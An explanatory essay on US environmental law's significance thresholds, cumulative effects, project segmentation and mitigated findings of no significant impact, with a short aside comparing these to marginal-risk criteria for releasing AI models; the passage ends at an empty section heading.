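# Significance Thresholds and Cumulative Effects in Environmental Law, and What They Teach About Marginal AI Risk Criteria

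## How can many insignificant projects add up to serious harm?

Environmental law mostly works one project at a time. When a company wants to build a factory, a road or a drainage canal, an agency asks whether that project's effects are large enough to matter. But much environmental damage has no single large cause. City smog, shrinking aquifers and lost wetlands build up from many projects, most of them small and lawful, and an official could truthfully say of each one that it would change very little. US federal guidelines warned as early as 1970 that the effects of many government decisions can be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable". The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental review, repeats the phrase in its *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*.

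Absolute risk is the total level of risk, whoever causes it. Marginal risk is the risk that one project or product adds to a stated baseline, the state of the world used for comparison. Similarly, a river has a total pollution load, and each factory on its banks adds to it. A threshold is a level at which the law's response changes. Some thresholds apply to the total, such as a limit on the pollution in a river, and others apply to the addition, such as an exemption for small discharges.

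A cumulative effect is the combined effect of one action and other past, present and foreseeable actions. The Council on Environmental Quality adopted a similar definition in its 1978 regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the US law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Those regulations counted other actions regardless of which agency or person took them, which matters because parties other than the applicant usually cause most of the total effect.

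### The arithmetic

Suppose a lake can take 100 units of a pollutant before its fish start to die, and it now holds 60. The regulator approves any project that adds less than 5 units. Ten firms apply, one after another, each with a project that adds 4. All ten pass, and the lake reaches 100. An eleventh firm's identical project passes the same test and takes the lake to 104.

The regulator applied the rule correctly eleven times, but the number 100 appears nowhere in the rule. It is also hard to blame the eleventh firm, because its project differs from the first only in its date. A firm that asked for all 44 units at once would have been refused, so the rule favours firms that can split a large project into smaller ones. A regulator who checked the total would have approved ten projects and refused the eleventh. That protects the fish, but it gives all the remaining room to whoever applies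 first, even if the eleventh project is the most valuable.

If each project adds 5% of whatever is already in the lake, the first adds 3 units, which brings the level to 63. The second adds 5% of 63, and so on. After eleven projects, the level is about 103. If the regulator had limited every project to 5% of the original 60, or 3 units each, the level would have been 93.

| Projects approved | Each adds 4 | Each adds 5% of the current level | Each adds 5% of the original 60 |
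|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 5 | 80 | 77 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 11 | 104 | 103 | 93 |
| 20 | 140 | 159 | 120 |

With a moving baseline, the rule allows larger additions as the lake gets dirtier. The twentieth project may add about 7.6 units, two and a half times what the first could add, and this still counts as a 5% increase. A fixed baseline slows the rise, but only a limit on the total stops it. Even with a fixed baseline, the last column passes 100 at the fourteenth project.

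The Council on Environmental Quality distinguishes additive effects from interactive ones, which can make the combined harm larger or smaller than the sum of its parts. For instance, several pesticides together may do more damage than one would predict from each alone. Damage also accumulates when a second disturbance reaches a site before the ecosystem has recovered from the first. Some effects, such as those of exposure to carcinogens, appear only after a delay, so a regulator may approve several more projects before the first one's harm appears. The limit itself is often uncertain. Where no definite threshold exists, the Council advises comparing the total effect with national, regional or local goals.

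### The tyranny of small decisions

The best-known name for this pattern comes from the economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), which treated it as a market failure. One of his examples was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's short retelling, *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way into town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

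This happens because each traveller decides only how to make one trip, while the railway adds up those trips to make one large, long-term choice about the whole line. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, a hundred consumers each choose a small option x, and the market produces a large outcome X, but those hundred people might not have voted for X if asked. Someone who drove to Ithaca in June but wanted the train to be there in a January snowstorm could not express that wish through the June decision about whether to buy a ticket.

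William Odum (1982), an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, applied the idea to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. He pointed to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned the loss, but owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, which together amounted to a decision about the coast that no one had put to the public. Canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water, added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades in a similar way. In Los Angeles, the air worsened through the 1940s and 1950s as people added factories and family cars.

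Odum's two-page essay contains no measurements of its own, and his claim that the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes is a reasonable guess. The environmental cases are also harder than the railway case. Ithaca's travellers lost a service they had neglected, whereas an owner who drains a marsh may gain from it while fishermen or people downstream bear the loss. Such an owner might well vote for the cumulative loss of the marshes too.

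Higher levels of government are supposed to set rules that constrain the small decisions below them. Odum argued that the problem persists because planners and politicians find it much easier to rule on a single tract of land than to adopt a plan for a region, and because national agencies get caught up in procedure and leave the matter to lower levels by default. He thought science had the same bias, because grants and tenure go to people who solve short-term problems. His remedy was a broader outlook among scientists, planners and politicians, but he did not expect to see it soon.

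### Why such problems are hard to regulate

More recent legal scholarship emphasizes outlook less and rules more. Rebecca Nelson's *Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law* (2025), which opens her book *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, contrasts cumulative harm with disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Such a disaster is horrific but legally fairly simple, because it is a single event. The Bathurst caribou herd in northern Canada, by contrast, is declining as several diamond mines, roads and exploration projects change its habitat. The hardest cases involve many different actors and activities, effects that interact unpredictably over long periods, and several bodies of law that each cover only part of the problem.

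In her next chapter, *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (2025), Nelson draws on research in fields from psychology to public administration to derive four functions that a body of law has to perform: conceptualization, information, regulatory intervention and coordination.

Conceptualization means deciding what the law should protect, within what boundaries, and how much change is acceptable. Science can guide this choice but cannot settle it, because ecosystems are always changing and have no natural resting point that could set the limit. For a desert oasis, the acceptable amount of change may depend on whether the law protects it as habitat for an endangered fish or as cultural heritage. In the lake example, someone chooses the number 100 at this step.

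The regulator then needs to know that the lake stands at 60. Nelson's chapter *Information* (2025) describes the task as comparing present or expected conditions with acceptable limits. This requires data on small and unregulated activities as well as large ones. Such data are expensive to collect, and agencies often record them in incompatible forms. A total may also mean little on its own, because a withdrawal by farms that is trivial for a large river would be catastrophic for a small stream in a dry region.

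Memory is a poor substitute for records because each generation tends to treat the conditions it grew up with as normal, and individuals tend to forget what they once saw. Researchers call this "shifting baseline syndrome", and Nelson cites evidence of it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. The effect resembles the moving baseline in the table, because people compare today with a recent, already damaged past, find only a small change, and tolerate it.

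Even a well-informed regulator may not intervene. A supertanker spill draws reporters, while ships cleaning their ballast tanks discharge more oil in total each year but get little attention. People who see the problem may conclude that changing their conduct would make no difference. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because each contributor causes only a tiny part of the harm and nobody intends it. Nelson also describes a "single action bias", in which decision-makers worry less after taking one protective step, even when the problem calls for several.

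The remaining function is coordination. In the San Francisco Bay delta, the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile, according to a government review that the Council on Environmental Quality cites. Voluntary cooperation among so many parties is unlikely. Research on shared resources suggests that users govern themselves best when the resource is small and local, its boundaries are clear and the users resemble one another. Cumulative problems usually have none of these features, which Nelson considers a main reason for formal rules.

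Nelson argues that the functions have to work together. An agency with excellent data but no power to refuse a permit cannot stop the harm from accumulating. But her framework is better evidence of what regulation can lack than of what succeeds. She draws her examples from 73 jurisdictions and says they show that an approach is possible, and she leaves testing how well each one performs to later research.

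### Limits on the total, and other legal devices

US air law provides a clear example of a limit on total pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set National Ambient Air Quality Standards for common pollutants, at levels that protect public health and welfare. An ambient standard is the maximum concentration of a pollutant allowed in outdoor air, averaged over a stated period such as an hour, a day or a year. It applies to the air people breathe, not to any particular chimney. The National Academies' *Regulatory Overview* explains that each state must therefore write a plan showing how its air will meet the standards and keep meeting them.

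An area is called an attainment area if its air meets a standard and a nonattainment area if it does not. Areas are classified separately for each pollutant, so a city can be in attainment for sulphur dioxide and in nonattainment for ozone. A new factory there that emitted both sulphur dioxide and the chemicals that form ozone could face different rules for each. An attainment area is like the lake at 60, where there is room below the limit and the law has to set how much of it can be used and by whom. A nonattainment area is like the lake at 104, where there is no room left and even a small addition makes an existing breach worse.

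The law has several tools besides ambient standards. A significance test determines whether one project's effects are serious enough to require a full study. Cumulative review requires the agency to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects. A cap on additions limits how much new projects together may raise pollution above a baseline. An exemption for small contributions lets a regulator disregard legally trivial, or *de minimis*, amounts. An offset is a reduction at one source that compensates for new emissions at another. A divided budget allocates the total pollution that a river or region can bear among sources or groups of sources.

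These devices would lead to different outcomes for the eleventh firm at the lake. Its project would pass a significance test applied only to its 4 units, and it would qualify for an exemption for anything under 5. Through cumulative review, the regulator would learn that the level was about to reach 104, but a duty to study an effect does not by itself require anyone to prevent it. A cap of 40 units on all additions, or a budget of 100 for the whole lake, would stop the project. An offset rule would let it go ahead if the firm could find someone else to cut 4 units.

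Some AI developers judge a new model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small additions could raise the absolute risk to a level that no one would have approved all at once. There may also be less chance to correct a mistake. Nelson notes that scholars generally advise regulators to adjust their rules as they learn how a cumulative problem behaves, but they make an exception for "extreme existential risks", which are too rare and too devastating to learn from.

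## How does US law decide whether a project's effects are significant?

Under NEPA, a finding that a project's effects are significant determines how closely an agency must study those effects before it decides. The finding does not stop the project, because NEPA mandates no particular outcome, as the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) repeats.

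### The steps from application to decision

An agency first asks whether it is considering a "major Federal action", which NEPA has defined since 2023 as an action subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. NEPA does not apply to any other action, and the Council on Environmental Quality (2026) advises agencies not to write exclusions for such actions. Because NEPA binds federal agencies, a company that builds a factory on its own land with its own money may never encounter it. If the factory needs a federal permit to fill a wetland, however, NEPA can apply to the agency's decision on the permit.

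Next, the agency checks whether the project fits one of its categorical exclusions, which cover types of action that normally have no significant effect, such as repairing a roof or resurfacing a road. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies created most exclusions by identifying existing activities that had consistently shown no significant impact. If the project fits one, the agency also looks for "extraordinary circumstances", such as a rare bird nesting beside the road. If it finds none, the review ends.

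If no exclusion applies and the agency expects no significant effect or is unsure, it prepares an environmental assessment (EA). This shorter study leads to either a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), sometimes based on promised mitigation, or an environmental impact statement (EIS), which examines the effects and the alternatives in more detail. An agency that expects significant effects from the start can go straight to the EIS. In 2023, Congress capped the length of both documents except in extraordinary circumstances, as the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in a July ruling.

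| Type of review | Expected effects | Page limit | Estimated share of reviews, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Normally not significant | No study needed | About 95% |
| EA | Not significant, or unknown | 75 | Less than 5% |
| EIS | Significant | 150 | Less than 1% |

The shares are Council on Environmental Quality estimates that GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in April 2014. By these estimates, about 950 of every 1,000 reviews end with an exclusion and fewer than 10 produce an EIS. The estimates are rough because agencies do not routinely count their exclusions or EAs.

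The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that energy-related actions also overwhelmingly used exclusions. It analysed about 120,000 NEPA documents that a national laboratory had collected, of which nearly 21,000 involved low-carbon technologies and nearly 11,000 involved fossil fuels. This is the largest public collection of such documents, but it does not include all of them, so it cannot replace the 2014 estimate.

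An agency that does not know how many exclusions it has granted can hardly know how much cumulative harm the excluded projects cause.

The definition of an exclusion now also requires agencies to consider less. The 1978 regulations, as reprinted by the Wisconsin Legislature, reserved exclusions for actions that have no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The statutory definition that Congress added in 2023 requires only that the category normally have no significant effect. An agency could read that as requiring it to consider the effect of a typical roof repair or well, but not the combined effect of a thousand of them.

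### Context and intensity

Congress never defined "significantly". For four decades the working definition came from the 1978 regulations, which required officials to consider an effect's context and intensity.

Context meant the setting in which officials judged the effect: society as a whole, the region, the locality and the interests at stake. For a project at one site, the local effects usually mattered most. Losing two acres of marsh is trivial for the United States, but those acres may be a quarter of the marsh a town has left.

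Intensity meant severity. Officials had to consider ten things:

- beneficial as well as harmful effects, since an effect could be significant even if it was good on balance
- effects on public health or safety
- unusual features of the area, such as wetlands, parks, prime farmland or historic sites
- how controversial the effects were likely to be
- how uncertain the effects were, and whether they involved unknown risks
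- whether the action might set a precedent for later actions with significant effects
- whether the action was related to others whose effects were individually insignificant but cumulatively significant
- harm to historic places or to scientific and cultural resources
- harm to endangered or threatened species and their habitat
- a possible breach of environmental law

Under the item on related actions, even a small effect was significant if officials could reasonably expect a significant cumulative impact. They could not avoid this finding by calling an action temporary or "by breaking it down into small component parts". At the lake, the eleventh firm's 4 units would have counted as significant because of the ten projects before it. The first firm's units might have counted too, if officials could foresee the ten projects that followed.

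The list had no weights or numerical cut-offs. Noise, a drained marsh and damage to a burial ground can't be measured in a common unit, and the same harm matters more in some places than in others. A numerical cut-off would also have had the same weakness as the 5-unit rule at the lake, under which every project passed but together they killed the fish.

But relying on judgement makes decisions less consistent. Two officials can apply the same ten considerations to similar projects and disagree about whether the effect on one endangered plant outweighs reassuring findings on the other nine considerations. Courts may let both decisions stand, because they ask whether an agency's conclusion was reasonable, and two opposite conclusions can both be reasonable. Agencies won 71% of the 32 substantive NEPA cases that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted in the federal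 appeals courts in 2025.

Regulators can make these decisions more consistent by sorting projects by type. Older federal highway rules, available from the Wisconsin Legislature, normally required an environmental impact statement for a new bus road outside an existing highway. Projects that were neither in that class nor excluded required an environmental assessment. Such a list is easy to apply, but a project's type is only a proxy for its harm, since a short bus road across a marsh may do more damage than a long one across a car park.

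The applicant and the agency also usually have a strong incentive to avoid a finding that effects are significant. GAO described the projects that need an EIS as likely to be high-profile, complex and expensive. This incentive sometimes helps the environment, as when a company moves a road away from a marsh to avoid a full study. In other cases the company changes only the description of the project, for instance by dividing it in two, which does nothing to protect the marsh.

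In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality encouraged agencies to set a monetary threshold below which projects would need no review, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A project's cost is much easier to check than its context and intensity. However, a cheap drainage ditch can destroy a marsh, and a developer can stay below the threshold by splitting a project's budget as easily as its building plan.

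### How the rules changed

Congress passed NEPA in 1969 with overwhelming support in both chambers (Behimer and Courchesne, *NEPA Without CEQ*, 2026), and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The Council on Environmental Quality at first issued guidelines. In 1977 President Carter ordered it to write binding regulations, which it issued in 1978 and which stayed almost unchanged until 2020.

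In July 2020, under President Trump, the Council replaced context and intensity with a shorter test based on the "potentially affected environment" and the "degree" of the effects. It also removed the definition of cumulative effects, which it restored in April 2022 under President Biden. In June 2023, Congress wrote the thresholds for EAs and EISs into NEPA. In May 2024, the Council brought back context and intensity in a revised form.

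Six months later, the D.C. Circuit cast doubt on all of these regulations in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, a case about a plan for tourist flights over four national parks near San Francisco. The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Park Service had found that the plan needed no environmental study because it would add little to existing flights. The court rejected the existing flights as a baseline because the agencies had never studied those flights under NEPA either. The agencies could therefore infer little about the flights' total effect from the plan's small marginal effect.

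In the same opinion, the court concluded that the Council had no power to issue binding regulations, although neither side had raised the issue. In January 2025 most of the court's active judges joined a statement that this conclusion was unnecessary to the decision. Three days later a federal judge in North Dakota reached the same conclusion about the Council's power and struck down the 2024 rule. An appeals court vacated that judgment in July, but by then the Council had withdrawn its regulations.

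President Trump had revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. The Council reasoned that without the order it might have no authority over other agencies, and on 25 February it issued an interim rule removing every version of its NEPA regulations, effective that April. It received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing. The rescission became final on 8 January 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, in June the Council also withdrew 18 guidance memos dating from 1976 to 2024.

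Each agency now follows its own procedures, many of which date from 30 June 2025. At the Departments of Energy and the Interior, the test resembles the one from 2020. Officials consider the affected area and its resources, and then the degree of the effects. To judge the degree, they look at short- and long-term effects, benefits and harms, and effects on public health and safety, the economy, and the quality of life of the American people. The test no longer separately lists uncertainty, precedent, or a project's relation to other small projects.

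The legal form of the procedures has also changed. The Department of Agriculture put its new procedures into a regulation, whereas the Department of the Interior moved much of its material into a handbook. Several agencies now rely on guidance they describe as non-binding. An agency can revise a handbook more quickly than a regulation, and opponents of a project may find it harder to hold the agency to a handbook's text. But separate procedures let each agency fit the review to its own work, which supporters gave as a reason for the rescission.

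### Segmentation

Segmentation means splitting one project into parts so that each part passes a test the whole would fail. Suppose a company plans a logging road and three timber sales that depend on it. The road alone may disturb little land, and each sale may look modest. If an agency reviews the four separately, it may never study their combined effect on the forest.

The 1978 regulations addressed this by requiring agencies to review "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if both depended on a larger action for their justification. Courts often ask whether a part has "independent utility", meaning it would make sense to build even if the rest were never built. A logging road might pass this test if it also served a village, but would not if it led only to the timber.

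Dividing a project is sometimes legitimate. A railway may take thirty years to build, and an agency cannot usefully study stations that nobody has designed. Any rule against segmentation therefore has to distinguish legitimate phases from divisions meant to evade review, which again takes judgement. The rule can apply to one firm that splits a 44-unit project into eleven parts, but not to eleven unrelated firms that each add 4 units, even though the lake ends up in the same state.

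In April 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance allowing agencies to apply several exclusions to a single action. The Council had previously discouraged this because of concerns about segmentation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, had already objected to the Interior Department's new approach to segmentation and connected actions.

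### The East Potomac golf course

*D.C. Preservation League v. U.S. Department of the Interior* shows how segmentation can work. The Trump administration wanted to replace the three layouts at East Potomac, a public golf course on federal land in Washington, with a single 18-hole championship course. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026), a full redesign, with new buildings, water features and road closures, would have triggered NEPA review.

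The government worked on the site in stages. In October 2025 it relied on one categorical exclusion to deposit more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil from the demolition of the White House's East Wing. It then ended the lease of the nonprofit that ran the course. The preservation league and two golfers sued in February 2026. Judge Ana Reyes repeatedly declined to intervene because the government assured her that the redesign was only a concept and would receive a full NEPA review.

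On Friday 9 October 2026, the government approved a tree management plan under a second exclusion. It notified the court at 4:55 p.m. and cut down nearly 430 trees the next day. Officials described the work as routine maintenance to protect the historic landscape. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Launches Late-Night Tirade Against Federal Judge Over Golf Course Renovations* reported that the plan listed 529 healthy trees for removal, and that crews also removed 200 trees the original paperwork did not cover. Within days, President Trump announced that construction would begin.

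Reyes issued a preliminary injunction on 26 October that barred further tree removal and required ten business days' notice of any irreversible change. She found that the government had probably violated NEPA by splitting the redesign into two projects and excluding each from review. Agencies routinely spread soil and remove trees, so either exclusion might have looked unremarkable on its own.

The government relied mainly on *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to defer substantially to agencies' judgements under NEPA. Reyes accepted that this deference covers how an agency decides where one project ends and another begins, provided the agency draws "a reasonable and manageable line". She found the line unreasonable here because two agencies controlled all the work, which was at one location and on a compressed timetable. She also reasoned that an exclusion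 involves no detailed environmental study for a court to defer to. In her view, courts could still review segmentation despite the repeal of the 1978 regulations.

The last point matters most for other projects because it suggests that the rule against splitting can survive without the regulation that spelled it out. But the ruling is preliminary and from a single trial judge. The evidence was also unusually favourable to the plaintiffs, since the president had publicly announced the plan that government lawyers called unfinished. In the opinion, quoted in NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026), Reyes wrote that "rarely, if ever, has the United States Department of Justice urged a federal court" to disbelieve a sitting president. A developer who keeps the overall plan private would be much harder to catch.

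The government appealed, and Reyes refused to suspend her injunction while the appeal was pending, Berg (2026) reported in *Trump Admin. Still Can't Cut Trees At DC Golf Course*. On 14 November she also blocked a planned closure of the park. She found that the official reasons, including the condition of the infrastructure, were probably a pretext for the redevelopment, according to Parry (2026) in *Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Closing Park in Golf Course Battle*. FOX 5 DC's *Battle over DC's East Potomac Park intensifies as golfers return after storm* reported that the order against closure was due to expire on 12 December and that a federal planning commission had scheduled a vote on the redesign for 31 December.

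KIOS's *East Potomac's future is unclear. Golfers keep showing up* (2026) described people still playing at East Potomac in early December without staff or flagsticks, some marking the holes with twigs and beer cans. If the plaintiffs win under NEPA, the agencies will have to assess the redesign as a whole, but they may still approve it afterwards.

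## What happens when promised mitigation makes a project count as insignificant?

When an EA predicts significant harm, the agency can avoid preparing an EIS, the full study, by attaching measures that reduce the harm and then issuing a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). Lawyers call this a mitigated FONSI. Mitigation covers anything that avoids, reduces, repairs or compensates for damage, from a shorter drilling season to a new wetland elsewhere.

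The agency first estimates the project's effects without mitigation. If these look significant, it chooses mitigation measures and estimates the effects again. If the second estimate is below the significance threshold, the agency makes the measures a condition of its approval and does not write an EIS. The agency makes both estimates before anything is built, so its finding depends on a forecast of how well the measures will perform.

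Suppose the regulator at the lake requires a full study of any project that adds 5 units or more. A firm plans a factory that would add 7, but promises to install a filter that removes 3. The factory now counts as a 4-unit project and needs no full study. If ten firms do the same, the regulator expects the lake to rise from 60 to 100. But if each filter removes only 1 unit, each factory adds 6 and the lake reaches 120. Unless someone measures the water, the regulator's records will still show 100.

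### Grizzly bears and half an acre of drilling

The D.C. Circuit's *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982) shows how courts came to accept such findings. The mining company ASARCO wanted to look for copper and silver in a wilderness in north-western Montana. It proposed drilling 36 holes in 1980 and a similar number in each of the next three years. Each drill site measured 20 feet by 20 feet, and together the sites would occupy about half an acre of the roughly 94,000-acre wilderness.

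About a dozen grizzly bears, a threatened species, may have lived in part of the area. The Forest Service expected little harm from the drill sites. It worried more that helicopters and crews would disturb the places where bears fed and made their dens, which logging and recreation were also disturbing. The Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency it consulted, concluded that the project was "likely to jeopardize the continued existence of the grizzly bear".

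The Forest Service then imposed conditions on the project. ASARCO had to stop work each year by 30 September, a month earlier than planned, and keep its helicopters to set corridors. Its workers could not carry firearms, could camp overnight only in emergencies, and had to remove their food waste every day. The Forest Service also agreed to close roads and to reschedule or cancel some timber sales. The Fish and Wildlife Service had designed these measures to "completely compensate" for the cumulative effects of the drilling and of other Forest Service activities. The Forest Service then issued a FONSI on the basis that the measures were in place.

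Environmental groups sued, and the court upheld the decision. It reasoned that NEPA requires an EIS only when significant effects will occur. If specific measures added before work starts fully compensate for a project's possible harm, the project does not cross that threshold. Under the court's earlier cases, an agency that relied on changes to a project had to show convincingly that they reduced any significant impact to a minimum, and any remaining impact could not be significant.

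Advice that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1981 supported the plaintiffs' position. It said agencies could base a FONSI on mitigation only if a law or regulation imposed the measures or the original proposal included them, and it warned against using the possibility of mitigation "as an excuse to avoid the EIS requirement". The judges gave this advice little weight because it was informal and came out about nine months after the Forest Service approved the drilling.

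The parties also disputed how much bear habitat would be lost. One figure, 3%, covered only the drilling. The other, a state game agency's 30%, covered the drilling and other activities together. The court accepted the FONSI partly because the Forest Service had also addressed the cumulative effects, which it could do because it controlled the roads and timber sales. A regulator that can set conditions only for the applicant could not have addressed most of that 30%.

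The court found the conditions enforceable because the Forest Service could suspend or revoke its permission if ASARCO broke them. But the judges were deciding whether the forecast was reasonable when the agency made it, so their ruling is not evidence that the bears kept their dens.

### No general duty to mitigate

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA does not require agencies to mitigate harm at all. The case concerned a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, for which the Forest Service had written a full EIS. The ski hill itself would do little damage, but it would bring houses, cars and wood stoves to the valley, where the state's largest migratory deer herd spent the winter. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of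 more than half.

The county and the state controlled most of the proposed remedies, such as rezoning the deer's winter range and limiting wood stoves. The EIS described the measures as conceptual. An appeals court therefore ruled that the Forest Service had to develop a proper mitigation plan before granting the permit.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. An EIS must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but the agency need not adopt a complete plan. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed – rather than unwise – agency action", so the Forest Service, after following the procedure, could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

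*Robertson* involved an EIS, which allows an agency to admit that a project will do serious damage and approve it anyway. An agency that relies on a mitigated FONSI has to claim that the damage will not be serious, and it cannot support that claim without the promised measures. A mitigated FONSI can therefore produce firmer promises than an EIS, even though the procedure is shorter. But the power to enforce those promises has to come from outside NEPA, usually from the terms of a permit, lease or grant.

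### A cheap improvement or a way round the study

Supporters of mitigated FONSIs can argue that these findings turn a company's wish to avoid an EIS into real protection, such as a shorter drilling season or a better filter. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA*, which argues for compulsory mitigation, concedes that NEPA has encouraged such measures "in a somewhat backhanded way" because courts accept these findings. It contrasts this with California's environmental review law, which requires public agencies to avoid or mitigate significant effects whenever feasible.

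Critics object that the agency relies on promised mitigation instead of investigating whether it would work. The agency has already predicted that the project would do significant harm without the measures, so a close look at the alternatives could be especially useful. Because the agency wants to avoid an EIS, it also has an interest in believing that the measures will work. The Cabinet Mountains plaintiffs made a similar objection, arguing that the Forest Service had no factual support for the measures' effectiveness. They lost, but the objection is stronger when an agency has consulted fewer biologists than the Forest Service did.

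The full study also has weaknesses. In *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen traced complaints about the law to its reliance on predictions made before a project starts, which are inevitably inexact and open to challenge. He argued that agencies often produce long, expensive and uninformative EISs to protect themselves in court. If he is right, a company that changes its project so that it needs only an EA may do more for the environment than one that pays for a thousand pages of forecasts, but nobody can know this without checking what happened afterwards.

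The disagreement is therefore largely a factual one about how often agencies and companies carry out the promised mitigation and how often it works.

### What is known about the promises

The evidence on promised mitigation is weaker than one would expect for a practice that replaces a full study. In its 2010 draft guidance on mitigation, the Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged that several studies had found agencies' follow-up limited and in need of improvement. *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA Mitigation* (2011), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, complained that even when agencies carry out their plans, they may not monitor the results or may not release them.

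A filter may work perfectly even if nobody monitors it, so the findings of poor follow-up provide no rate of failed mitigation to apply to the lake. They do mean that a regulator often cannot tell a working filter from a broken one.

Even a count of completed measures could mislead. Richard Fristik, a US Department of Agriculture official, found in his short paper *Mitigation Under NEPA* (2012) that project reports for rural water and wastewater systems often padded their lists of mitigation with standard building practices, permits that the law already required, and measures for harm that the analysis had not predicted. An agency could complete nine of the ten measures on such a list and still omit the only one that made the project's effects insignificant.

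The choice of what to measure also matters. Fristik describes a case in which the Army Corps of Engineers issued a mitigated FONSI for mining that removes mountaintops and dumps the rock into stream valleys. The Corps relied on one-to-one replacement of the lost streams. A federal appeals court let the permits stand, but dissenting judges objected that the Corps had not accounted for the streams' ecological function. A new channel can support much less life than the stream it replaces, and an inspector who checked only whether the company had dug the channel would miss the difference.

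### The 2011 guidance

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) tried to make such promises easier to check. In a marked change from the warning of 1981, it accepted mitigated FONSIs as legitimate if the agency or the applicant committed to the measures and there was a mechanism to ensure they were carried out. The Council also wanted agencies to publish the commitments and, as far as possible, to state them as measurable performance standards. A maximum level of sediment at a named point, for example, would be a better commitment than "protect the stream."

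So that the measures could be enforced, the Council advised agencies to write them into permits and grants and to make funding or approval depend on them. It wanted agencies to monitor whether the measures were carried out and whether they worked, and to make the results public. It also agreed with commenters that measuring conditions before a project starts gives monitors a baseline. Without one, an inspector who finds few fish in a stream cannot tell whether the project drove them away.

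The Council defined a mitigation failure as a promised measure that was missing or worked less well than predicted. Such a failure casts doubt on a mitigated FONSI, because the effects may have been significant after all. The guidance did not require the agency to restart the review, but if some federal action remained, the agency was to consider a supplementary study and use its remaining opportunities to fix the problem. An agency has more leverage when it can suspend a mining permit than when it has already paid out a construction grant.

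The guidance also said that baselines for later projects "must, of course, reflect true conditions", including past experience with mitigation. Under that rule, the lake regulator with ten weak filters would have to record 120 instead of 100 before considering the eleventh firm.

Agencies differed in how seriously they took their promises. Fristik compared the Army's rules with those of Rural Development, an agency within his own department that finances infrastructure in small communities. Under the Army's rules, mitigation did not count until someone had budgeted money and assigned staff for it. Projects could not start until the Army had funded all the required measures or analysed the effects of leaving them unfunded. Its contracts could include penalties, and its monitoring instructions called for baseline studies and replicated measurements.

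Rural Development also required legally enforceable measures and wrote them into its financing agreements. But its rules had far less detail on monitoring, and Fristik found no clear line of accountability between the agency and its borrowers. He thought the comparison somewhat unfair, because the Army and Rural Development have very different missions and budgets. He compared written procedures, so his paper does not show that the Army's measures protected more wildlife.

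### What remains after the rescission

The Council's May 2024 rule made part of this advice binding. An agency that based a FONSI on mitigation had to identify the enforceable measures and its authority to enforce them, and prepare a plan for monitoring and compliance. Those duties ended with the rest of the Council's regulations, including the rules that the 2011 guidance explained.

The mitigated FONSI survives because the Cabinet Mountains ruling rested on NEPA's own requirement of significant effects, which Congress has kept, and because permit conditions still bind the company that holds the permit. But the common obligation to follow up has weakened. An agency can still promise to monitor a project as carefully as the Army once did, but it now has more freedom not to. Most of the new agency rules leave such matters to non-binding guidance, according to the National Law Review's *CEQ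 Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026). The Department of Energy has also reserved the right to depart from its own procedures case by case, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025).

The Council has extended the reasoning behind mitigated FONSIs to projects that get even less study. Its April 2026 guidance lets an agency modify a project to avoid the extraordinary circumstances that would otherwise rule out a categorical exclusion, as Greenberg Traurig explains. For example, if a rare bird nests beside a road, the agency might resurface the road outside the breeding season and skip both the EA and the EIS.

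The same guidance makes it easier for agencies to create new exclusions by citing past NEPA reviews as evidence that a type of project normally has no significant effect. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the previous guidance, from 2010, required agencies to validate the predictions in those reviews by monitoring completed projects. An agency could now cite a series of mitigated FONSIs without knowing whether the mitigation worked. If it then left the mitigation measures out of the new exclusion, later projects would avoid study because earlier ones had promised measures, such as filters, that the later ones lack.

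## Must an agency count the effects of other projects?

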